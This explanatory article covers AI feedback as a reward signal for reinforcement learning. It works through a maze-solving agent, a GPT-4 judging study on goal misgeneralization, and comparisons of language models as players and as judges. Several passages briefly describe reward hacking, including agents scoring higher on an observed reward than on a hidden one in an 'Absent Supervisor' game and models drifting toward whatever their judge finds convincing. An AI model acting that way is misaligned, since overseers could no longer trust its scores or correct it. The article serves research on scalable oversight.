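# AI feedback as an oversight signal for reinforcement learning agents

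## How a model's judgement becomes a reward

AI feedback is a training signal that comes from one AI model's judgements of another system's behaviour. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a game with a score, a programmer can write a rule that calculates the reward. For tasks without a score, developers first relied on human judges, and since 2022 they have increasingly used language models. Using a language model as the judge is easy to accept when it could have done the task itself, but harder when it has to supervise a system that is learning a task it cannot do.

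### A mouse in a small maze

Suppose a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze of sixteen squares. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) writes mazes as text so that a language model can read them. In its notation, 1 is a wall, 0 is open floor, 2 is the start and 10 is the cheese.

```
0   0   0   0
0   1   1   0
0   1  10   0
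2   0   0   1
```

Squares have coordinates (row, column), counted from (0, 0) at the top left, so the mouse starts at (3, 0) and the cheese is at (2, 2). The mouse moves one square at a time, and it stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. Researchers call this kind of environment a grid world.

The mouse is the agent, the system that reinforcement learning trains. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses moves: for each square, a probability for each of the four directions. Before training, the policy is close to random. A trajectory is the record of squares and moves in one attempt, or in part of one. Here are two:

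- A: (3, 0) → (3, 1) → (3, 2) → (2, 2). The mouse reaches the cheese in three moves.
- B: (3, 0) → (2, 0) → (1, 0) → (0, 0). The mouse climbs the left-hand side and is in the top corner after three moves.

The reward is a number attached to each step. In the maze game that Nait El Barj and Sautory used, the reward is 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 for any other move. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, trajectory A is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The mouse in B can still go round by the top and the right-hand side and reach the cheese on its ninth move, for 0.9⁸ × 10, or about 4.3. Over many attempts, the moves in A lead to a higher discounted reward, so the training algorithm makes them more probable.

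The 10 is the true reward, the measure of success that the experimenter cares about and can compute. Without it, the mouse can learn only if a person or a model judges its attempts.

### From human judges to AI judges

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places a system called TAMER near the start of this line of work. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it took them. But agents that learn from raw experience can need thousands of hours of it, which is too much for people to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of feedback needed. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict those choices and then supplied the reward at every step. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots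 did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. In both cases, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Some of the people in that study were already judging behaviour they could not perform themselves. The method was intended partly for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. In under an hour, the researchers used 900 comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, without writing a reward function for them.

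Human judgement is still expensive, though. According to Lambert, one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Human judgement is also often wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes mistakes people make because they lack time, attention or care from those they would make on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes a well-known case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover a simulated hand in front of it, which misled the people judging it.

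Research into supervision that avoids these limits is called scalable oversight, but the term has more than one meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses it for the problem of supervising a system on a limited budget. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants to reward it for an office they would be happy with after hours of inspection, but has time only to check for visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses it to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. An AI judge that costs a fraction of a cent per label greatly eases the budget problem, but doesn't by itself help when the judge is weaker than the system it judges.

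*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought AI judges into the standard method. The researchers wanted to train a chatbot to decline harmful requests without using human labels of harm. They showed a language model a harmful prompt, two possible answers and a principle from a short written list, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They combined these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and used that model to train the chatbot. Crowdworkers preferred the result to chatbots trained on human labels of harm. The researchers called the method "RL from AI Feedback", and Lambert describes it as a default in the field today.

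The judge in that experiment could do the task, since the model had rewritten its own harmful answers into harmless ones in the first stage of training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about cost but weak evidence about judges facing tasks beyond their ability. Bai and colleagues expected such supervision to extend to more powerful systems only if the supervisor's capability could grow in proportion to the agent's and the supervisor stayed aligned with the intended goals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Ordinary AI feedback is widely used, so the gap is in the use of methods designed for judges less capable than the agent.

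### The pipeline, with one pair worked through

To start training, the experimenter runs the mouse's current policy for a batch of attempts, stores the trajectories and draws pairs from them, such as A and B.

The judge then gets a prompt with the goal, a key to the notation, and the maze and trajectory for attempts A and B. It names the attempt it prefers. The experimenter records the answer as two weights, μ(A) and μ(B), which add up to 1. If the judge prefers A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If it calls a tie, each weight is one half.

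Next comes the reward model, which has to turn choices between whole trajectories into a number for each move. Write R(A) for the sum of its outputs over the moves in A. The usual link between these sums and the judge's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The experimenter adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible, summed over all the pairs:

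loss = −[ μ(A) × ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) × ln P(B preferred to A) ]

Suppose the untrained reward model gives the moves in A a total of 0.5 and those in B a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 0.38. The judge prefers A, so the loss is −ln 0.38, about 0.97. Adjusting the network to reduce the loss raises A's total and lowers B's. When the totals reach 1.5 and 0, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The pair now has less influence on the network, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals is equal in size to the probability assigned to the answer the judge did not give. That probability has fallen from 0.62 to 0.18.

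Identifying which of A's three moves deserves the credit takes more than one labelled pair. If the judge also prefers A to a trajectory that reaches (3, 2) and then turns back, more of the credit goes to A's last move.

The same arithmetic shows how a judge's errors affect the reward. Suppose 80% of many labels on pairs like this one favour A. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability is 0.8, which puts the totals ln 4, or 1.39, apart. If only 60% favour A, the gap shrinks to 0.41, but A still has the higher total and the mouse still learns to go right. If the judge misreads the notation and favours B 80% of the time, the gap becomes −1.39 and the mouse learns to go up the left-hand side. So with enough labels, random errors mostly weaken the reward, while consistent errors can reverse it. This matters particularly for AI judges because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, their labels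 have little noise but a lot of bias, the reverse of human labels.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for random slips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps predicted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so one absurd label adds at most −ln 0.05, about 3, to the loss, however far apart the predicted reward totals are. The assumption does not protect against a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

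*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every move raises the totals for both A and B by 3, so all the probabilities above stay the same. This shift is harmless for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but it can be a problem for agents that take many steps. If the mouse's attempt ends at the cheese, a bonus of 1 per move rewards the mouse for staying away from it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their environments, because when an attempt ends carries information about the task.

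Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's output, just as it would on the true reward. The new policy visits squares that the old one never reached, where the reward model has no labels, so the experimenter usually collects more. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the beginning, one agent playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Developers of language models also penalise the policy for drifting away from its starting point, which limits reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. This penalty doesn't suit the mouse, because it starts with random moves and has no good policy to stay near.

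### The forms that feedback takes

A judge can give other kinds of feedback besides preferences, and its preferences can compare single observations instead of whole trajectories. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, asked models which of two observations showed more progress towards a goal. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, the fitted reward model rewarded picking up the key and opening the door, although the environment rewarded only reaching the goal.

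For a yes-or-no verdict, the model judges a single trajectory, in this case by whether the mouse reached the cheese. The answer is yes for A and no for B. The experimenter can use the verdict directly as a reward of 1 or 0, or train a reward model to predict it. A wrong verdict either rewards behaviour that doesn't deserve it (a false positive) or withholds a deserved reward (a false negative). Verdicts are also coarse, since a mouse that stops one square short of the cheese gets the same 0 as the mouse in B. The signal can concern safety instead of success, as in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), where agents in grid worlds have to work out what is dangerous from one-bit warnings.

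With a scalar score, the judge might give A nine out of ten and B three. A score carries more information than a verdict if a nine means the same thing from one trajectory to the next. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked better than scores even when a program supplied the true reward totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for the network to fit.

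A reward can be a similarity score, which doesn't require asking the model a question. A vision-language model trained to match pictures with text turns an image of the board and a sentence such as "the mouse is at the cheese" into two lists of numbers, and the reward is how close the two lists are. This takes little enough compute to run at every step. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes a hybrid in which such a model labels pairs of trajectory segments and a more trusted and expensive source labels a selection of them.

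A model can also advise the agent on which action to take, such as going right from (3, 0). The agent may follow the advice or learn to imitate it. To give good advice, the model must be able to choose the next action, which is part of the task itself, whereas the other forms of feedback only require it to judge how well something went. Klissarov and colleagues make a similar distinction between using a model directly as the policy and using it to produce rewards from which an agent learns its own policy.

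### What the judge has to know

A judge cannot produce a path from the start to the cheese. What must it know so that training on its feedback raises the agent's true reward?

To reach a verdict on A, the judge only has to check that each square is next to the one before, that none of them is a wall, and that the last one holds the cheese. It doesn't have to search for a route. Nait El Barj and Sautory found that GPT-4 could rarely solve a maze but usually recognised whether a given trajectory had reached the cheese. They concluded that a supervisor only needs to assess behaviour against the goal.

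Comparing two failed attempts at a maze is harder than telling a success from a failure. Suppose one mouse stops at (2, 0), in the same row as the cheese and two columns away, but a wall between them makes the shortest route four moves. Another mouse stops at (0, 3), which looks farther away but is only three moves from the cheese. To rank these attempts correctly, the judge has to work out the shortest routes, or at least their lengths, which is most of the task it is assumed to be unable to do. An untrained agent rarely reaches the cheese in a large maze, so early in training nearly all pairs consist of two failures. The common claim that judging is easier than doing may therefore be true for only some of the labels a training run needs.

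Good labels are not enough either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out conditions for training on a substitute for the real task. A high score on the substitute must reliably indicate success at the real task, this must remain true when the agent moves from training to use, and the agent's performance must also carry over. A judge that makes no errors on the training mazes meets the first condition on those mazes but does not guarantee the others.

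### Why researchers use mazes and grid worlds

In a maze, a few lines of code can check whether the mouse reached the cheese and find the length of the shortest route. The experimenter can then grade the judge by counting its false positives and false negatives, checking its preferences, and confirming that it cannot solve the maze itself. Comparing the agent with a second one trained on the true reward shows how much the judge's errors hurt performance. Grading a judge takes more work outside such environments. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and the experimenters use experts or answers known in advance to measure how well the non-experts did. On two sets of hard questions, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the chatbot alone.

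Grid worlds also let an experimenter hide part of the true reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test games, the agent sees one reward while the designers score it with a hidden performance function. In one game, an item on the direct path to the goal gives the agent 5 points and then randomises 90% of its later moves, and the hidden function subtracts the 5 points. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that on a game called Absent Supervisor, agents averaged 25.8 on the reward they could observe and 12.3 on the hidden one. Designers still have to choose the hidden measure, and in the 2017 games an agent that does nothing, and so does no harm, can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

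Mazes lack much of what makes supervision hard. The whole board fits into a prompt, the rules never change, and success is unambiguous. In research or policy advice, people may disagree about what counts as success even after looking closely. The mouse also produces only a list of squares, so it can't persuade a judge, whereas a language model in training writes the text its judge reads and can drift towards whatever that judge finds convincing. And a model may be weak at mazes mostly because it reads grids poorly, which would make it a poor stand-in for a judge that lacks the expertise to follow an argument.

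## GPT-4 as judge of a maze agent

Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4 to fix a fault that a mouse agent had learned from a correct reward. They trained the mouse in mazes where the cheese was in or near the upper right corner, asked GPT-4 to compare its attempts in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, and turned the answers into a new reward. GPT-4 could solve very few mazes itself, so the experiment bears on whether a judge can supervise a task it cannot do.

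### The mouse that goes to the corner

If the cheese is in the upper right corner of every training maze, a mouse that has learned to go to the cheese takes the same paths and earns the same reward as a mouse that has learned to go to the upper right corner, so training doesn't favour either one. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the first mouse finds it, while the second takes an efficient path to the upper right corner, where there is no longer any cheese.

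Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has a capability failure instead. Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout, and the corner-seeking mouse scores badly once the cheese moves.

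Langosco and colleagues distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of a path. They calculate how probable the path is if the mouse is heading for some square, and how probable it is if the mouse follows a fixed rule that maps what it sees to how it moves. If heading for a square explains the path better and the reward is still low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid world. For a mouse that walked to where the goal used to be, the negative log-probabilities were 14.1 for goal-seeking and 30 for the fixed rule, where lower means a better fit. For a mouse that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, they were 72 and 69.

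Their mazes come from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. In one experiment they let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the upper right, and varied its side length from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved results in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another Procgen game, where a coin normally lies at the far right of the level, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

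The failure is often partial. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the networks from the maze experiment, mainly the one trained with a region of size 5. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to that square or to the corner, and three such distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. A judge may therefore have less to correct at size 5 than the phrase "go to the corner" suggests, although the networks for sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the upper right part of the maze at all.

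### From 300 trajectories to a new reward

Nait El Barj and Sautory let the cheese appear in regions of size 1 to 10. They trained a base agent on the true reward for all 75 million steps. They trained a second agent on the true reward for 50 million steps and then stopped.

The researchers then gave 300 of the mouse's trajectories to GPT-4, with the mazes written as text, and asked in what other settings the mouse might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the point that the mouse's training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. This is weaker evidence of insight than it looks. The one answer they print in full lists eight possible weaknesses, including moving walls, larger mazes and decoy cheeses. A change in the cheese's position is second on the list. The researchers pursued only that item, which they already knew from the earlier work was the right one. The list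 also reads like general advice about reinforcement learning, so GPT-4 might have produced much the same one without seeing any trajectories.

Nait El Barj and Sautory chose not to use the obvious remedy, which was to continue training with the true reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They wanted to model a situation where the experimenter has no access to the true reward in the new mazes, or cannot change the training mazes. They therefore ran the agent in the new mazes only to observe it, collecting 158 trajectories of at most 50 steps. The mouse reached the cheese in 46% of them.

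They then paired trajectories from mazes of equal dimensions, which gave 1,800 pairs, and asked GPT-4 which of each pair it preferred. A reward model learned from the answers through the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally the agent returned to its original mazes, with the cheese back in its corner region, for the remaining 25 million steps. Its reward there was

R′ = λ × (learned reward) + (1 − λ) × (true reward)

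The method itself uses λ = 1, which replaces the true reward with the learned one. Setting λ = 0.5 weights the two equally.

### GPT-4 contradicts itself when the order changes

GPT-4 showed position bias, preferring the second trajectory in 56% of comparisons and the first in 43%, with no preference in the remaining 1%. To counter this, the researchers showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. If GPT-4 prefers trajectory A both times, A gets a weight of 1. If it prefers whichever trajectory came second both times, it has chosen each one once, so each gets a weight of one half.

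Nait El Barj and Sautory don't report how many pairs ended in such a contradiction, but their other figures give a lower and an upper limit. A pair with a consistent answer adds one vote to each slot, so the 13-percentage-point gap between the slots must come from pairs where GPT-4 chose the same slot twice, which means at least 13% of pairs. The upper limit comes from how well the reward model predicted the labels on a validation set. It was right 39% of the time when it predicted a tie (its precision) and found 80% of the actual ties (its recall), so it predicted 0.80 / 0.39, or about 2.05, ties for every real one. For clear preferences, the same calculation gives about 0.55 predictions for every real one. These predictions can't add up to more than the number of pairs, so ties were at most about 31% of the validation labels. Given the 1% above, few of these ties can have been true indifference.

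If only one of the two mice reached the cheese, these half-and-half labels pull the totals for success and failure closer together. Averaging removes the preference for a slot, but it also removes some of the information about the mouse.

The order of the options still affects newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was 0.083 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-4 in the maze study, it was about 0.07. This measure can understate how often order decides the verdict, because pairs where the judge picks the first slot in both orders cancel out pairs where it picks the second slot in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*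 (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, and swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs. Order also affects judgments of robot trajectories. The model in *Event2Reward* (2026) correctly preferred a success to a failure 92.6% of the time when the success came first and 99.3% when it came second.

### How good was the reward model?

When the reward model predicted that GPT-4 would clearly prefer one trajectory, it was nearly always right (precision 0.95 to 0.97), but it missed almost half of GPT-4's clear preferences (recall 0.52 to 0.53). Nait El Barj and Sautory consider these conservative predictions useful because they may filter out noise in the labels.

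Both figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with the facts. If GPT-4 had misread the same kind of trajectory every time, a reward model that copied the mistake would have scored just as well. The researchers could have checked the preferences against a program that detects whether the mouse reached the cheese, but they report no such check.

The validation set was also easier than it sounds, because most of its pairs included a trajectory the reward model had already learned to rank in training. The researchers held back 16 of the 158 mazes and validated on 388 pairs, each with at least one trajectory from a held-back maze. Sixteen trajectories can form at most 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs among themselves, so at least 268 of the 388 pairs (69%) matched a new trajectory with one from the training set. Each training trajectory had already appeared in about 20 training pairs.

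A model that ranks whole trajectories accurately may not give good rewards for single steps. In *Event2Reward*, a reward model trained on preferences ranked held-out pairs of robot trajectories with high accuracy, but agents trained with it averaged a score of only 19.4% on four reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 36.7% for a reward trained on relations between stages of progress.

### What the mouse learned

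Every version of the fine-tuned agent reached the maximum average reward of 10 in its training mazes. In test mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent with λ = 1 did better than the base agent for regions of size 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and matched it for the other three sizes. The gain was largest at size 4.

The method produced no gain at size 1 because the cheese is always in the corner. A mouse that heads for the corner always reaches the cheese, so a reward that distinguishes between seeking the corner and seeking the cheese makes no difference. In large regions, the base agent learns to find the cheese on its own, which leaves little to correct. The method can therefore only help at intermediate sizes.

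Mixing in the true reward weakened the effect. With λ = 0.5 and a region smaller than 4, the agent generalised no better than with the true reward alone. Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the learned reward contains mild, infrequent penalties for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and that the true reward outweighed them. In larger regions, the difference between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 faded.

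The true reward does little to discourage the mouse from visiting the corner on its way to the cheese. This experiment uses a discount factor of 0.999, so cheese reached ten steps late is still worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰, or 9.90. A mouse that walks to the corner first and then finds the cheese three squares away loses almost nothing, so another reward could improve on the true one.

The pattern is encouraging but far from secure. The researchers report training two agents in this set-up, the base agent and the fine-tuned one, and mention no repeats with different random seeds and no error bars. Each score is an average over the last 1.5 million steps, which smooths out fluctuation within a run but not differences between runs. The gain at size 9 with none at size 8 looks like such a difference. If chance alone decided each size, seven gains and no losses would have a probability of 1 in 128. But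 if the three draws were really small losses, seven or more gains out of ten would happen by chance 17% of the time.

It is also unclear how long the base agent trained. The main text gives 75 million steps, but the appendix lists 50 million for base training and plots the agent's reward only that far. Those entries may describe only the first phase of training. If the comparison used the agent from 50 million steps, it had a third less training than the agent it was compared with. The base agent also isn't an exact replication, since Langosco and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million steps on Procgen's hard setting and Nait El Barj and Sautory used the easy one.

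### Did GPT-4's judgement cause the improvement?

Nait El Barj and Sautory stress that the agent's policy never sees the test environment during training, but the reward model learned from 158 trajectories in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, as in the test mazes. The fine-tuned agent therefore had indirect access to information that the base agent lacked, no matter who labelled the pairs. To isolate GPT-4's contribution, one could fit a second reward model to correct labels for the same pairs and a third to shuffled labels, then train an agent with each. Comparing GPT-4's agent with the correct-label agent would show how much GPT-4's errors reduced performance. If shuffled labels worked as well as GPT-4's, its judgement would have contributed nothing.

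Trajectory length could also explain the results. An attempt ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, while failures run to the 50-step cut-off, so successes are nearly always shorter. A reward model that gave −0.1 for every move, regardless of where the cheese was, would assign −2 to a 20-move success and −5 to a failure. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give a 0.95 probability that the judge prefers the success, so such a model could score well in validation. It might even help the mouse, because a penalty per move favours walking straight to the cheese over going by way of the corner. The benefit would be absent at size 1 and present in regions of moderate size, which is roughly what the researchers found. The published results don't rule this out, but it would be easy to test by adding a fixed penalty per move to the true reward.

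A mouse can also find the cheese by chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, an agent moving at random took 96 steps on average to reach a goal, against 4 for a trained agent. The limit was 500 steps, so the random agent usually reached the goal in time. Larger mazes with dead ends are harder to solve by chance, but even there a policy that wanders more can earn a higher test reward without any preference for cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute part of the gain to greater exploration. Counting which way the mouse goes at the square where the two routes part, as Mini and colleagues did, would distinguish a change of goal from a change in how much the mouse wanders.

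Finally, many of GPT-4's preferences must rest on something other than whether the mouse reached the cheese, such as the length of the route or how close the mouse came. With a 46% success rate, random pairing yields one success and one failure only about half the time (2 × 0.46 × 0.54). In the other half, both mice succeeded or both failed, yet GPT-4 named a favourite in 99% of all comparisons. These preferences may be sensible, but the study did not measure their quality.

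### The 77% and the 10%

Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude from a separate test that a judge only needs to assess behaviour against a goal. They showed GPT-4 trajectories in 100 mazes, half of them successful, and asked whether the mouse had reached the goal. It answered correctly 77% of the time. When asked to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved 10%, all of which needed three moves or fewer.

The two percentages have different starting points. A coin toss would get 50% on the yes-or-no question, while random moves almost never solve a maze of any length. Norman and colleagues recommend correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa:

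κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Corrected for chance, GPT-4's verdict accuracy falls from 0.77 to (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54. That is still well above its 10% success rate at solving mazes, but the gap is smaller than the uncorrected one. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 68% to 85% for the verdicts and about 3% to 22% for the solutions.

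The simplicity of the yes-or-no question matters more. GPT-4 received the maze as a grid of numbers and, in the format the researchers describe, the trajectory as a list of coordinates. To answer, it only had to find the 10 that marks the cheese, work out its row and column, and compare them with the last pair of coordinates. If the trajectories came from the game, which doesn't let the mouse through walls, GPT-4 didn't need to check the moves in between, and a few lines of code would have scored 100%.

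GPT-4's 77% accuracy is poor for a task that is close to a lookup. The errors suggest that it had trouble reading the grid, which would also have hurt its attempts to solve mazes. Later models solve far more mazes, so the 10% solve rate is specific to GPT-4 at the time.

### What a 77% judge does to a pair

Suppose the judge gives a separate verdict on each trajectory, is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and makes independent errors. The experimenter then uses the two verdicts to rank a success against a failure.

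| Verdict on the success | Verdict on the failure | Resulting order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Not reached | Correct | 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% |
| Reached | Reached | Tie | 0.77 × 0.23 = 18% |
| Not reached | Not reached | Tie | 0.23 × 0.77 = 18% |
| Not reached | Reached | Reversed | 0.23 × 0.23 = 5% |

GPT-4's labels give the correct order 59% of the time, a tie 35% and the reverse order 5%. If a tie counts as half a vote for each attempt, the successful one gets an average weight of 0.59 + 0.18 = 0.77. A reward model fitted to many such labels gives the successful attempt a total reward that is ln(0.77 / 0.23), or 1.21, higher than the other's. The mouse would still learn to go to the cheese, but from a weaker signal.

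The researchers don't report the balance between false positives and false negatives, but its effect is limited. If GPT-4 recognised all 50 successes and made all 23 errors on the 50 failures, it would rank a success above a failure 54% of the time, tie them 46% of the time, and never reverse them. The average weight on the success would again be 0.77. With independent errors and this overall accuracy, reversals can't exceed about 5%.

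The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that GPT-4's errors are independent. If GPT-4 tended to mistake an arrival in the upper right corner for an arrival at the cheese, its errors would reward the habit that the researchers wanted to remove, and more labels would only reinforce them. Each of the 158 trajectories also appears in about 23 pairs, so a single misreading can affect about 23 labels. The 1,800 pairs therefore contain much less independent evidence than their number implies.

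The table is also only a model of the judge. In the actual experiment, GPT-4 compared trajectories directly and hardly ever called a tie, so nearly all the ties came from pairs where it contradicted itself when the order was swapped. Its accuracy on pairs could be higher or lower than 59%.

### Later work on the same failure

The GPT-4 experiment seems to have no published replication, but other researchers have since studied the failure it tried to correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the maze with the cheese usually in the top left corner, ran each setting with several random seeds and reported standard errors. Ordinary training on the true reward produced corner-seeking mice unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

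They also prove why a small share α of training mazes that separate the two goals may not be enough. Suppose the return ranges from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in all the other mazes, so its average return is at most α below the optimum. Real training stops short of the optimum by some margin ε, so it may settle on the corner-seeking mouse whenever α is no larger than ε.

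The proposed remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the mouse gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the algorithm keeps choosing those mazes. With this method, it was enough for 1% of the mazes to be of this kind. But the method depends on a good estimate of regret. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version with a poor estimate did worse than ordinary training.

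Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the training goal changes partway through, as it did for the mouse after 50 million steps. They trained 108 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different objects, and tested each agent on 276 combinations of two objects. What an agent learned to seek in the first stage still influenced it after the second. When the objects from the two stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and was slower to value the new feature.

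Both phases of the GPT-4 experiment used mazes with the cheese near the same corner. If locations behave like colours and shapes, the first phase would have entrenched the habit that the second was meant to break. The learned reward might then help more if introduced earlier than two-thirds of the way through. Varying the length of the first phase could test this.

The regret method requires a reliable true reward in the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, which is the opposite of what Nait El Barj and Sautory assume. An AI judge could in principle supply that reward, and would need to judge relatively few mazes. But one of the regret estimates compares the best return the mouse has ever had in a maze with its current average. If the judge's verdicts on a maze were erratic, the best would be high and the average low, so the algorithm would preferentially select the mazes where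 the judge was least reliable.

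## Language models compared as players and as judges

The maze experiment covered one game and one model, and its yes-or-no question was close to a lookup. Klissarov and colleagues posted a broader comparison in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested language models as players that choose every action and as judges whose preferences train a separate agent. On three of four kinds of task, the agents trained by a judge clearly outperformed the player, even though the player was a more capable model than the judges.

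### Four tasks and two roles

MiniWob is a collection of small web-page exercises. The researchers picked five hard ones, including ticking the right boxes and playing noughts and crosses. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word and learns from coloured tiles which letters are right. NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. Its levels are new each time, most of the map is hidden, and a game can take thousands of moves. MetaWorld is a simulated robot arm, which in this study had to open a drawer, knock a ball into a goal or sweep an object into a hole.

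The researchers used GPT-4o as the player, without fine-tuning it. They gave it example solutions and prompted it to reason step by step, and to criticise and revise its plan before acting. It had to use each environment's basic actions, such as single keypresses in NetHack.

Llama 3 judged observations from the three text environments, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged images of the robot. Each comparison used two observations drawn at random from trajectories. Llama 3 chose the one that showed more progress, or neither. In NetHack, its prompt listed killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as progress, and the player's prompt contained the same advice. PaliGemma was asked separately whether each image satisfied the task, and the preference was derived from its two answers.

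The rest of the pipeline was as usual, and the agent never received the true reward. The researchers used training settings from earlier work on each environment without tuning them. They averaged every result over ten runs with different random seeds, so these results are more reliable than those from the maze.

### What the judges and the player achieved

GPT-4o matched the agents trained on AI feedback only on MiniWob. Klissarov and colleagues connect this to the size of the actions. Clicking a named button is closer to ordinary language than a small motor command is. Action size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also fell short on Wordle, where each action is a complete word.

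Changing the models made little difference except on the robot, where Llama 3.2-V was a significantly better judge than PaliGemma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro played about as well as GPT-4o, and Qwen 2.5 judged about as well as Llama 3.

The researchers also compared preferences with three other ways of getting a reward from a model. Scores from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well as preferences on MiniWob but much worse on NetHack. Rewards based on the similarity between an observation and a written goal did worst overall. The third method was to have the model write the reward as a program, and its success depended on what other information the model received. On MetaWorld, a program that GPT-4o wrote from images alone led to 0% success, compared with 79% when it was also given an expert demonstration. With numerical readings instead of images, GPT-4o's programs reached 5%, or 76% when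 the prompt added background knowledge about the environment. Preferences from the much smaller PaliGemma reached 72% without a demonstration or background knowledge. The margins of error on the three high figures are 6 to 8 points, so the results are about equal, but preferences required less input from the experimenter.

Agents trained on AI feedback averaged 89.93 on a normalised scale across the four environments, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. Klissarov and colleagues don't claim that a judge's reward is better, since an expert can always put more knowledge into a reward. The average also includes MetaWorld results obtained after they fine-tuned the judge. Without fine-tuning, some of the robot agents failed.

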